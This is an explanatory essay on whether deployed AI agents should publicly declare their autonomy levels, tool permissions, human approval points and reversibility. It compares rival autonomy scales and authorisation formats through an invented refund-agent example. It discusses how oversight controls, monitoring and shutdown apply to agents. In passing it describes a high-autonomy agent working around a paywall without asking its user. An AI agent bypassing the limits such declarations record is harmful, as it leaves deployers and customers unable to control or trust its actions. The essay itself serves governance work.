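# Should deployed AI agents publicly declare their autonomy level and permissions?

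## What a declaration about an AI agent would say

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal, choosing at least some of the steps itself. Its tools may let it send messages, change records or spend money, so a mistake can lose someone an order or a payment. A declaration is a written record about one agent in one particular use. It covers what the agent may decide, which tools it can use, where a person must approve its actions, and which of its actions someone can undo. Whether organisations should have to publish these records is an open question in AI governance.

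The name of the model behind an agent reveals very little about the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Two customer-service agents on the same model can differ greatly in autonomy and permissions. One might draft replies for a clerk to check, while the other closes accounts without human review. Developers also sometimes offer a single model as separate products with different safeguards and access rules. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

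Existing proposals differ on who should write the record and who should see it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, suggest certificates that an outside body would issue to an agent's developer, mainly for the benefit of other developers and other agents. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) contains a template for an internal authorisation that an organisation completes before releasing an agent into its own workflows. A public declaration would go further than either by letting the people an agent deals with read the record, which is its main attraction. But someone must keep the record accurate as settings change, and dishonest readers can use it too.

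### Models, agents and deployments

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four components: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The model only turns input into output, so on its own it can write an email asking a bank to move money but cannot send it. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails under which the model works. Tools are the services it can use, such as email or expense software. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that submits receipts from a business trip. Without tools, it could read a receipt but not file it. A different harness could require it to get the user's confirmation before filing anything. The data within its reach and the stakes would also differ between a laptop on a company network and a personal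 phone.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system works independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. For a declaration, the useful distinction is whether the system chooses its own steps. A script that refunds every order cancelled within an hour is ordinary automation, and anyone who reads its code knows what it will do. Nobody can predict an agent's behaviour from its code in that way, so a separate record of its limits adds information.

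A deployment is one agent set up for one use, with particular tools, permissions, instructions and users. The developer is the organisation that builds either the agent or the platform others use to build it. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to use and sets its permissions. One developer's product may have thousands of deployments, each set up differently.

### An invented example: the refund agent

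Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day. The agent can read and cancel orders, send emails and pay refunds of up to 100 euros on its own, but it must ask staff before paying more. About 80 requests a day exceed the limit, so the agent can close the other 920 or so without staff review. If it paid 100 euros for each of those, the shop would pay out about 92,000 euros in a day, a total that is not obvious from the phrase "up to 100 euros".

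Businesses can already require approval for refunds requested by AI agents. *Set up two-party approvals*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, explains how an administrator can make refunds above a chosen amount wait for a designated reviewer. Software agents can connect to Stripe with a tagged key, and Stripe's default rules require approval for refunds requested with that key. The administrator can change the conditions or the reviewers, or delete the rule. One shop could therefore require approval for its agent's refunds while another shop using the same model and Stripe does not, and a customer would have no way to tell which was which.

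### Capability, autonomy and authority

A declaration has to separate three properties that people often conflate when discussing agents. Capability is what the agent can do if nothing stops it. Autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person's involvement. Authority is what the deployer allows it to decide or do on someone's behalf.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy should be separated from capability. They imagine an agent whose model, tools and request are fixed, and the request is to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI. In one version, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. In another, the agent draws up the plan and does the reading, while the user comments, asks for changes or pauses the work. The agent is equally capable in both versions, but its developers have left more to the user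 in the first. Feng and colleagues arrange such versions on a five-level scale. An agent with little capability can also be highly autonomous. For example, one that can only call a calculator may run all day without supervision.

Engineers treat autonomy in much the same way. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models (the harness), describes autonomy as a harness parameter that operators can adjust for each task, tool and organisational policy. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working platform where coding agents help scientists run computing workflows at one of three settings. At "assist" the agent only proposes changes, at "approve" it acts but asks before riskier steps, and at "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. Because the deployer can change an agent's autonomy, the developer cannot declare it once and for all, and a declaration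 may be out of date within hours.

An agent's authority is different from its autonomy. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy and very little authority. A personal digital assistant needs far more scrutiny because it may read sensitive data on several platforms and act in its user's name. The Forum's 2026 playbook adds that organisations understand what their agents can do but struggle to define what the agents should be authorised to do.

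The refund agent may well be capable of paying out 5,000 euros, since a large refund takes the same steps as a small one, but it has authority for only 100. Whether it could pay 5,000 depends on its permissions, meaning the access to tools and data that the surrounding software grants or refuses. If the shop has written the limit into the agent's instructions but the payment software would accept any amount, the agent has authority for 100 euros and permission for much more, so a declaration that gave only the 100-euro limit would mislead.

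### The four things to record

The first entry in a declaration is decision authority, which covers what the agent may decide on the deployer's behalf and within what limits. The shop's entry might read, "The agent may pay a refund of up to 100 euros without asking anyone."

Tool access covers the systems and data the agent can use, whether or not its instructions mention them. Here the entry would be, "The agent can read orders, send emails, cancel orders and issue refunds."

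An approval point is a step at which the agent must stop until a person, or a stated substitute, agrees. The shop has one: "A refund above 100 euros waits until a member of staff approves it." Deployers can set approval points for each action separately. In Anthropic's applications, for instance, a user can let the agent read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation.

An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects within a stated time and at a stated cost. To show which mistakes can be undone, a declaration might include the sentence, "Staff can re-enter a cancelled order while the goods are in stock, but nobody can recall an email."

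Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that an action's reversibility should be treated separately from whether a person must approve it. Approval is a choice about the design of the workflow, while reversibility is a property of the action. A payment is just as hard to recover after a manager has approved it. The paper therefore separates writes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, from those that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

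Their examples also show why a single autonomy rating could not replace the four entries. One agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. It is highly autonomous, but it can only read outside sources and cannot alter any official record. Another updates database records and sends formal notifications, but only when a human operator triggers each step. A reader who saw only the autonomy rating would worry about the first agent and overlook the second, although only the second can take actions that are hard to reverse.

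### Why model cards and system cards do not do this job

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The main worry behind it was uneven performance. Commercial face-analysis systems had made more errors on darker-skinned women, and this was discovered only after release. The card was meant to be useful to the people a model affects as well as to engineers, and in that sense it is a precursor of the declaration. But the format has no section for permissions such as a spending limit, which would not apply to a model like the one in one of the paper's two sample cards, which detects smiles in photographs.

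System cards cover more than the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison in which the model is an engine, useless for transport without the rest of the car. A system card describes the whole car. The paper credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system and not in the model alone, and counts 22 cards that Meta has published on systems such as the ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish system cards, but there is no agreed format, and many cards still mostly describe the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has long sections on biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities and the safeguards around them. Those topics are important, but a customer disputing a refund would not learn from them who can settle the dispute.

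The nearest thing to a declaration among these documents is probably OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). It lists the agent's tools: a visual browser, a terminal with restricted network access, and connectors to outside services such as Google Drive. It names actions that require the user's confirmation, including purchases and emails. It also describes a "watch mode", which pauses the agent if the user goes inactive or leaves the conversation while the agent is logged into, for example, a bank account. The card cannot include details of a particular deployment, such as which accounts a user has connected or how much that user will let the agent spend.

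Staufer and colleagues, working from outside the companies, tried to fill part of the gap by writing an "agent card" for each of the 30 products in their index. Each card has 45 fields, including autonomy level, approval requirements and means of emergency stop. They used public information and found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Each card still describes a product, not an individual deployment of it. Where a company sells a platform for building agents, the card covers the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. If the shop had built its refund agent on such a platform, the card would describe an agent with more tools and perhaps fewer checks than the one the shop's customers deal with.

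### Who would read a declaration, and how to judge one

A single text is unlikely to suit everyone who uses the declaration. A customer of the shop wants to know whether a person will look at the case, and what can be done if the agent cancels the wrong order. Staff need to know which decisions will be passed to them. Another firm's software, such as a courier's booking system that receives a cancellation from the agent, needs a machine-readable answer to whether the agent may bind the shop. Auditors will want entries specific enough to compare with logs and settings. A regulator has to look at many deployers at once, so it cares more than the others about a common format.

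Whoever the reader is, a declaration has to pass three tests: is it clear, is it true, and does anyone act on it?

Writing a clear declaration is harder than it looks. Lassiter and Bent cite research in which people using agents were unsure what the agents could do, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. Technical writing can be unclear too. *PegasusAI Studio* says in one sentence that submitting a workflow always requires the user's confirmation, and in another that an agent on autopilot acts without any, so it is unclear what happens when an agent on autopilot submits a workflow. Even the refund agent's simple rule is incomplete, because it covers paying refunds of up to 100 euros but not refusing them. A customer whose claim for 60 euros has just failed would care most about refusals.

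A true declaration matches both the agent's settings and its behaviour. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before it takes actions with outside effects. In OpenAI's tests, it asked 91.0% of the time across relevant actions, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and 100% of the time before completing financial transactions. Stripe's approval rules interrupt the transaction itself, whatever the model has learned to do. "The agent asks before it pays" could describe either arrangement. An auditor can check the claim for Stripe by looking up the setting, but checking it for ChatGPT agent requires repeated testing, because asking is a tendency the model learned.

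Even a clear and true declaration may not help customers. Anthropic has found that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. At the shop, 80 requests in an eight-hour day come to one every six minutes, on top of the staff's other work. If the staff approve every request without reading it, the entry about human approval is still accurate, but customers who rely on it get no benefit.

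## Choosing a scale to state autonomy

A declarer may want to put a single autonomy rating at the top of the record, because readers take in "Level 3" faster than a page of limits and approval rules, but the rating cannot replace the four entries. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, argues for a rating using the example of cars. Regulators, manufacturers and insurers all understand that the driver of a car with Level 2 automation must stay engaged and watch the road. Agents have no such common scale, and the several rival scales give the shop's refund agent different numbers.

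### Where the levels come from

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known early scale in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its ten levels grade how a person and a computer share a single decision. In the version that later papers usually reprint, the computer offers no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, narrows them to a few, and then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 the computer acts on its own. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

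This scale treats a decision as one event. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split it into four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. When a customer claims 150 euros, the refund agent looks up the order and assesses the claim without help, and only the payment waits for staff approval. Staff are then judging a case that the agent has prepared and may already have decided, so their approval is a weaker check than "a person decides" suggests.

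Several current autonomy scales follow the format of one for cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) first published that standard, J3016, in 2014, with six levels from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) explains that the middle levels differ in what the driver must do. At Level 2, the driver must remain engaged. At Level 3, the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take control. At Level 4, the car needs no intervention under specific conditions.

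The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it intended the feature to work. Tesla, for example, told California's regulator in 2020 that its city-driving feature was Level 2. The level doesn't indicate how well the car drives, and nobody has to measure how often drivers intervene. A car that hardly ever needs correcting is still Level 2 if its maker designed it for an attentive driver.

Design intent works well enough for cars because the maker decides what the feature does before anyone buys it. The developer of an agent platform decides much less, because each deployer sets its own limits.

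### The current scales

Four current scales define each of their levels. Three are by Feng and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Reavis, and the fourth is a table in ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI terminology. All four run from low to high independence, but the same number often means different things on different scales.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: the agent | ISO/IEC 22989: the system | Reavis: the agent |
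|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | Acts only as its principal dictates | Is under an operator's full control | Gives information; people take every action |
| 1 | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent | Performs one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Assists an operator | Acts after a person approves each action |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over | Performs a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged, ready to take control | Automates some sub-functions under outside control | Carries out a plan that a person has approved |
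| 3 | Consultant: gives expertise and preferences while the agent leads | Performs most tasks; needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Performs a specific function for a sustained time while someone stands ready to take over | Decides within set limits and escalates beyond them |
| 4 | Approver: resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | Performs all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal keeps oversight outside them | Performs parts of its mission without outside intervention | Acts across a broad scope while people watch for anomalies |
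| 5 | Observer: can read logs and switch the agent off | Performs all tasks without oversight or control | Performs its whole mission without outside intervention | Can set its own goals, with only strategic oversight |
| 6 | – | – | Can change its goals or domain of use without outside oversight | – |

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by how much its design leaves for the user to do. In their research example, an L2 agent that meets a paywall notifies the user, who decides whether to get the article or skip it. An L4 agent asks for a password at a login screen and ignores whatever else it cannot open. An L5 agent works around the obstacle without asking the user. The difference between L3 and L4 is smaller. Before writing its report, an L3 agent might ask the user what the report should achieve, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks only for a yes or no.

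Each level in Feng and colleagues' scale comes with controls that the agent must offer. At L2 the user must be able to take over the work, and at L4 the user must be able to choose the conditions under which the agent seeks approval. At L5 the only control is an emergency off-switch. The developer sets the level, though Feng and colleagues would like an outside body to certify it. The scale leaves out the agent's access to tools, which they treat as part of a separate property called agency, so "L5" does not show whether an agent can move money.

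Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the driving levels to grade how much an agent can do without its principal, the person or group it acts for. They don't say who should assign the level. Whoever does has to judge which decisions are critical and which circumstances count, and the definitions give little guidance on either. They grade the agent's effect on the world, the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can handle separately from its autonomy.

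ISO/IEC 22989 grades automation and reserves the word "autonomy" for its top level, where a system can change its own goals or domain of use. By that definition almost no commercial agent is autonomous, including ones their makers advertise as autonomous. The standard is a vocabulary, so it gives no procedure for assigning a level. It also makes little distinction between the kinds of help people give. Advising an agent and approving its payments both count as outside intervention, although they require very different work from staff.

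Reavis grades an agent's autonomy by what a person approves: every action at Level 1, a whole plan at Level 2, and a set of limits at Level 3. The organisation that deploys the agent assigns the level, and he proposes that higher levels need more senior approval. A business owner might authorise Level 1, while an executive would have to formally accept the risk of Level 4. He offers the scale as a sketch and wonders whether three levels would work as well as six.

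The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, recommends that organisations define their agents' autonomy on a scale from L0 to L5, and it ties duties to the level. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), L0 means direct human control and L5 means that users are observers. The word "observer" suggests that the profile uses Feng and colleagues' roles and adds a level zero. At L4 and L5, the profile calls for emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and a system for managing permissions by role. It also recommends that companies buying agents require disclosure of autonomy levels in their risk assessments. Vendors therefore have a reason to prefer an L3 rating to L4, and the profile acknowledges that organisations apply such classifications inconsistently.

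### Grading the refund agent

A grader using Feng and colleagues' scale must first identify the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services, whether a person or another AI. At the shop, that seems to be the customer who asks for the refund. But the customer cannot plan, edit or approve anything, read a log, or turn the agent off. The customer therefore has less control than an observer, the user role with the least control, so no level on the scale fits.

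The scale makes sense here only if the shop is the user. The staff do not plan the agent's work or share it, which rules out L1 and L2. The agent does not consult them about how to handle claims, which rules out L3. It stops for their approval under a condition the shop chose, so it is L4.

On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the shop is the principal. The agent settles most requests alone, and staff decide the large ones. If a refund above 100 euros is a critical decision, the agent is at level A.3. An assessor could also say that the agent does everything alone in certain circumstances, when the claim is no more than 100 euros, which would make it A.4. However, their definition of A.4 gives aberrant behaviour as the example of when oversight returns, and a claim for 150 euros is routine. A.3 is therefore the better fit, though the definitions do not conclusively determine the level.

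The agent's mission is to handle refund requests, and it handles 92% of them without outside intervention. This puts it at level 4 in the ISO table, where a system performs part of its mission alone. Level 5 would require it to handle every request alone. Level 3 would require someone ready to take over the work, but the shop's staff only approve payments.

Reavis gives a example close to the shop's case, in which an agent can approve expenses up to $1,000 and must escalate anything larger. He puts it at Level 3, provided that software prevents the agent from crossing the limit. A written policy is not enough, nor is a system that only detects violations afterwards. If the shop's limit exists only in the agent's instructions, the shop cannot properly declare Level 3. The agent would be closer to Level 4, where people rely on noticing when something goes wrong.

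So the same agent is L4, A.3, 4 or 3, because the scales measure different things. Feng and colleagues look at how much the staff contribute, which here is only a yes or no. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider whether the decisions left to people are the critical ones. The ISO table uses the share of the work that the agent completes alone, and Reavis uses the form of the permission.

The scales disagree even more about a single large refund. Reavis's scale puts an action that waits for a person's explicit approval at Level 1, near the bottom. Feng and colleagues' scale puts the refund at L4, because the agent has done all the preparation and the staff member who clicks "approve" acts as an approver. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only the numbers would think they referred to different agents.

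A shop that graded its agent A.3 and then wrote "Level 3" in its declaration might conclude that the Berkeley profile's extra duties did not apply, although the agent is L4 by the roles that the profile seems to use. A declaration therefore needs to name the scale beside the number. Even then, readers who assume that all such levels measure autonomy may misread it, since Google Cloud's five-level classification, according to PPC Land, sorts agentic systems by complexity.

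### What a single level hides

Critics object that autonomy is only one of an agent's properties. Lassiter and Bent list it as one of five, which also include the ability to learn and to stay consistent over time. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, complains that debates about programming agents conflate separate questions. He thinks a single scale worked fairly well while engineers were mostly deciding how far to trust one agent, but that it has no place for the skill of running many agents at once.

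A scale that measures one thing is still useful if its label is accurate, as "L4: staff approve" is for the refund agent. But if readers see only that number, they will probably mistake it for a rating of the whole agent.

A product can also span several levels. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at L1 and GitHub's Copilot agent at L3, so a buyer who relied on the name "Copilot" could misjudge its autonomy by two levels. Grading deployments instead of products removes much of this confusion, but the refund agent is a single deployment and still behaves differently above and below 100 euros. Its L4 grade suggests that staff approve its decisions, but they do so for only about 80 requests in 1,000 and are at most observers for the other 920.

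Users can also change an agent's autonomy level, as they can in *PegasusAI Studio*, and Reavis suggests that an agent might drop from Level 3 to Level 1 automatically during a security incident. A declarer can handle this by stating the highest level that the settings allow, as Feng and colleagues' certificates would. That statement remains true when users choose a lower level. However, it makes a careful deployer look the same as a careless one, unless the careful deployer locks the higher settings and declares the lower maximum.

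The most serious objection is that an agent's level does not measure the stakes. If the shop raised its limit from 100 to 1,000 euros, the worst single mistake would cost ten times as much, but the agent's level would stay the same on all four scales as long as a few claims still exceeded the limit. An agent with a high level can also be harmless. Feng and colleagues think developers may be able to justify an L5 agent if it runs in a closed simulation, where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

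Autonomy levels can exaggerate differences in risk. Feng and colleagues imagine an L5 agent that earns money entirely on its own and an L4 agent that needs a user's simple approval to do so. They consider the two similarly risky.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel address stakes with a separate measure, efficacy, which combines how much an agent can change with the kind of environment it works in. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people. In a physical environment, it handles tangible objects directly, and its effects may be irreversible. An agent that can only observe is rated E.0 in all three. One with minor impact is rated E.1 in a simulated environment, E.2 in a mediated one and E.3 in a physical one. The scale rises to E.5 for comprehensive control of a physical environment.

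The refund agent fits none of these environments well. It can make a 60-euro payment without a human intermediary, so its environment is not mediated, but a bank transfer is not a tangible object either. An assessor would have to choose between E.2 and E.3. The gap is odd because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce efficacy by contrasting an AI adviser that recommends trades with one that executes them, and many commercial agents likewise act through software that moves money or changes records. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do call the grid initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale or reversibility could improve it.

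Reavis would instead pair each level with the type of action. For financial transactions, Level 1 might require approval of each payment, and Level 3 might limit amounts and recipients. He leaves open whether any AI should have Level 4 autonomy over money. His approach suits declarations better than a general impact score because the shop can state its limit in euros, which anyone can understand. A declaration already has entries for limits and reversibility, so the level does not need to convey the stakes. It does need to appear beside those entries, because a website that displayed only the level would mislead people.

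Grading also depends on judgement, as the choice between A.3 and A.4 showed. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) argues that this is true of existing classifications in general, and that separate classes are too coarse. It proposes a continuous score for each task, based on how far the user delegates to the agent, how far the agent consults the user, and how far they collaborate. An organisation could track the score from development until it retires the agent.

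Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in a simulation of the beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which the businesses along a supply chain order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. Businesses nearer the factory benefited from more autonomy, while those nearer the customer did worse. The researchers take this as support for treating autonomy as separate from capability. The result also means that declaring a more exact score does not show whether the autonomy is a good idea in a particular place. A customer would learn more from "staff approve refunds above 100 euros" than from a score of 0.7. The score seems more useful inside a company, where a sudden rise could alert managers that an agent had stopped consulting anyone.

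### Doing without levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, found that competing definitions had confused developers, buyers and commanders, and that trying to reconcile them had wasted time and money. The Board also thought that levels drew attention to the machine, when the important question was how people and machines shared the work. People supervise every system to some degree, and their role can change between phases of a mission.

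The Board's replacement was a framework for describing that division of work. Designers would set out which cognitive functions the people and the computer each perform, how the division varies by mission phase and level of command, and which trade-offs the design involves. Applied to the shop, the framework would be more informative than any of the four numbers, because it would record that the agent assesses every claim, decides the small ones alone, and prepares the large ones for staff to decide.

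Even so, the driving scale appeared two years later, and most people who have since written about governing agents have proposed levels of their own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the best reason for this, arguing that without gradations, rules would treat very different agents identically, and would either burden the harmless ones or leave dangerous ones with too little oversight. A regulator can also attach a duty to "L4 and above" much more easily than to a page of description. The Board was writing for a department that could assign staff to study each system, which a regulator with thousands of declarations to sort cannot do.

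If one number is too crude, the declaration could give a range. The refund agent would be "L4 to L5" on Feng and colleagues' scale, or "Level 1 to 3" on Reavis's. A range is short and shows that the agent's behaviour varies, but readers cannot tell which actions fall at which end. The shop's customers need to know this, because a claim for 60 euros is treated differently from a claim for 150.

A profile would either give several grades or describe the agent in plain words. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on their four dimensions and apply the method to systems as different as the Go program AlphaGo and a Waymo driverless car. Their profiles are good for comparing kinds of agent, but a customer would have to learn four scales. A profile in plain words, like the Board's division of work, has no scales to learn but is harder to sort or compare.

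Stating a level for each type of action keeps most of the benefits of both. Using Feng and colleagues' role names, the shop could write that staff are approvers for refunds above 100 euros and observers for smaller refunds, cancelled orders and emails. This stretches the definitions a little, since Feng and colleagues wrote them for whole agents. Stating several levels also makes the record longer, and Reavis worries that grading actions separately could become unwieldy. An agent with hundreds of tools would need them grouped, perhaps by how serious a mistake would be.

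For most deployments this still seems the best choice. People who have never seen the scale can understand the role names, provided the declaration also says whose role it is, so "shop staff approve" is better than "user as approver". If a buyer or regulator also wants a single number, the shop can name the scale and give the highest level that any action reaches. For the refund agent that would be L5, one level above its overall grade, and the 80 requests that staff approve would no longer obscure the 920 that they do not. Going through the actions one by one would also force the shop to decide who, if anyone, checks a refusal.

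## Recording decision authority and tool access

After a shop lists each of its agent's actions, it has to record which ones the agent may take, with which tools and within what limits. Three recent formats have fields for this. The World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile is a document that managers complete and sign. A Policy Card is a file of rules that software can read and enforce. The agent card that practitioners requested in a 2026 study is a short summary of one agent in a company's inventory. All three mainly serve the organisation that runs the agent, so a public declaration can borrow their fields but will need simpler wording.

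### The Agent Capability and Authorization Profile

The profile, known as ACAP, is the authorisation template in the Forum's May 2026 playbook, written with the consultancy Capgemini. Each ACAP covers one deployment, so a shop that used the same agent for refunds and ordering stock would need two. If several agents work together, one ACAP covers the whole system and lists each agent's role, tools and memory.

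Duet, in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, illustrates the need for such a record with a café in Stockholm that an AI agent manages as an experiment. The agent ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed. Duet blames unclear boundaries and insufficient oversight, among other things. An ACAP could have required a person to approve any order above a set value, though it would not have made the agent better at planning menus.

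The profile has seven sections, each with a test for when it is complete.

| Section | What it records | When it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose, and which tasks fall inside and outside it | The organisation has approved the purpose, limits and escalation triggers, and named an owner |
| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, types of data and jurisdictions | The owner has accepted a description of all of these |
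| C. Authority and consequential events | What the agent may and may not do, and the checks on actions with serious effects | Every permission has a category, and every consequential event has a checkpoint and an approver |
| D. Controls and enforcement | How software and access rights hold the agent to its limits | Working controls enforce the limits in C, and the agent cannot bypass them in normal operation |
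| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The tests the agent must pass before release, or before it gets more authority | The agent has met the thresholds for its level of risk |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent does in use, what goes wrong and what changes | Monitoring is live, and staff have practised escalating a problem |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Who approved the agent, and when they will review it | The required people have signed and have set review dates |

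Sections C and D contain most of the information a declaration needs about authority and tools. In Section C, the deployer sorts the agent's actions into three categories: permitted, conditional and prohibited. For the refund agent, paying 60 euros is permitted, paying 150 is conditional on staff approval, and changing a customer's bank details might be prohibited. The playbook's appendix calls the first category "independent", which is clearer because a conditional action is also permitted once its condition is met.

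Section C also includes a register of consequential events, meaning outputs with a significant legal, financial, security, safety, ethical or reputational impact. The definition also mentions customer-facing interactions, so on a broad reading every email from the refund agent belongs in the register. For each event, the deployer records the action, why it matters, whether it is reversible, the required checkpoint, the approver and the escalation path. The Forum accepts that large deployments may use fixed software rules instead of a person as the checkpoint, so customers who read "checkpoint" in a public declaration could wrongly assume that a person is involved.

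The completion tests make ACAP more demanding than a questionnaire. If the shop's 100-euro limit existed only in the agent's instructions, the shop could complete Section C but not Section D, which requires a technical control behind every limit. For critical limits, having another AI system watch the agent is not enough on its own. The Forum also wants the profile to list every connection made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to link agents to tools, along with each connection's scope and the conditions for revoking it.

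However, the organisation applies these tests to itself, and they check whether a limit exists and works more than whether it is sensible. A shop that let its agent pay 10,000 euros without approval could complete every section if its own risk owner agreed. The playbook also has no completed example, so two shops could fill in the same section in very different detail.

Under ACAP, an agent that calls on another agent cannot delegate authority it does not have. The agent that receives the request may do only what both agents' profiles allow. Suppose the refund agent asks the shop's accounting agent, which may pay up to 5,000 euros, to send a customer 400 euros. The accounting agent could normally make that payment alone, but here it can pay only 100 euros without staff approval, because the refund agent's limit is lower and the lower limit applies.

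The rule works only if the payment software can identify the agent that started the request. If it receives only the accounting agent's credentials, it will pay the 400 euros. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that records of delegation help services decide what to authorise, but the services must enforce the limits. The problem is harder outside the shop because an agent card in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, lets the recipient authenticate the requester but not check its legal authority, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

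An ACAP is an internal record, and the playbook does not require the organisation to show it to customers. The Forum hopes that ACAPs might one day accompany agents between organisations, but for now presents them as a tool for companies deploying agents.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a much more public record, a registry that would list what each agent may do on a company's behalf and tie each permission to a cryptographic key. For example, an agent might have authority to trade one class of assets, in one market, for up to $10,000, until a set date. Anyone dealing with the agent could check the registry first, and a transaction outside those limits would fail to verify. An entry would omit most of what an ACAP contains, including tests and incidents, but an outsider could use it to check whether the agent can commit the company to a particular deal.

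### Policy Cards

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a format that software can check and enforce. A card has ten sections: metadata, scope, applicable policies, controls, obligations, monitoring, performance thresholds, change management, links to standards, and references. Many of these overlap with ACAP. The main difference is in the controls section, where every rule has the same parts: the actor, the requested action, its target, the conditions, and whether the software should allow the action, deny it or require escalation. Any exception needs a named approver, a justification and an expiry time.

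One sample card governs an agent that makes payments at a bank. The agent may pay up to 2,000 without approval if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the payee is not new, and the payment passes a few other checks. A supervisor must approve payments with a higher risk score and payments of 1,000 or more to a new payee. The agent may not pay at all if the customer has failed identity checks or sanctions screening finds a match.

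Rules this precise make gaps easier to find. A low-risk payment of 500 to a new payee fits none of these three rules, because the first excludes new payees and the second starts at 1,000 for them. A low-risk payment of 3,000 to a familiar payee also fits none of them. Mavračić prints only a selection of the card's rules, so others may cover these cases. But the paper's validator, a program that checks cards for errors such as missing sections and impossible dates, has no listed check for situations that no rule covers.

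A default rule closes such gaps. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that Cedar, the policy language of Amazon's cloud-computing business, denies every action that no rule permits. It also denies any action that one rule permits and another forbids. A written declaration can set the same default with one sentence: "The agent may not do anything that is not listed here."

Mavračić describes two ways to enforce a card, which offer very different assurance. A gateway between the agent and its tools can block a call that breaks a rule. Alternatively, the agent can read its own card and decide whether its next action complies, which makes the card closer to an instruction. A machine-readable card need not be public. Mavračić suggests that organisations could encrypt cards so that only authorised agents, and perhaps regulators, can read them.

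### The agent card that practitioners asked for

In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and domain experts, at companies expanding their use of agents, about what they needed to know. They also drew on a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. The interviewees wanted an inventory of agents first, because employees were creating so many that nobody knew what existed or who owned it. They then wanted a card for each agent, like a nutrition label.

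The card would list the agent's owner or deployer, its developer, a risk assessment, its inputs and outputs, its abilities, its expected behaviour, its autonomy level, and the tools and other agents it interacts with. The most distinctive field is "evidence of least privilege", which would show that the agent has access only to what its task requires. The refund agent's card could list every operation that its payment key allows beside those the agent needs. This would make it obvious if the key could also change the bank account that receives the shop's income.

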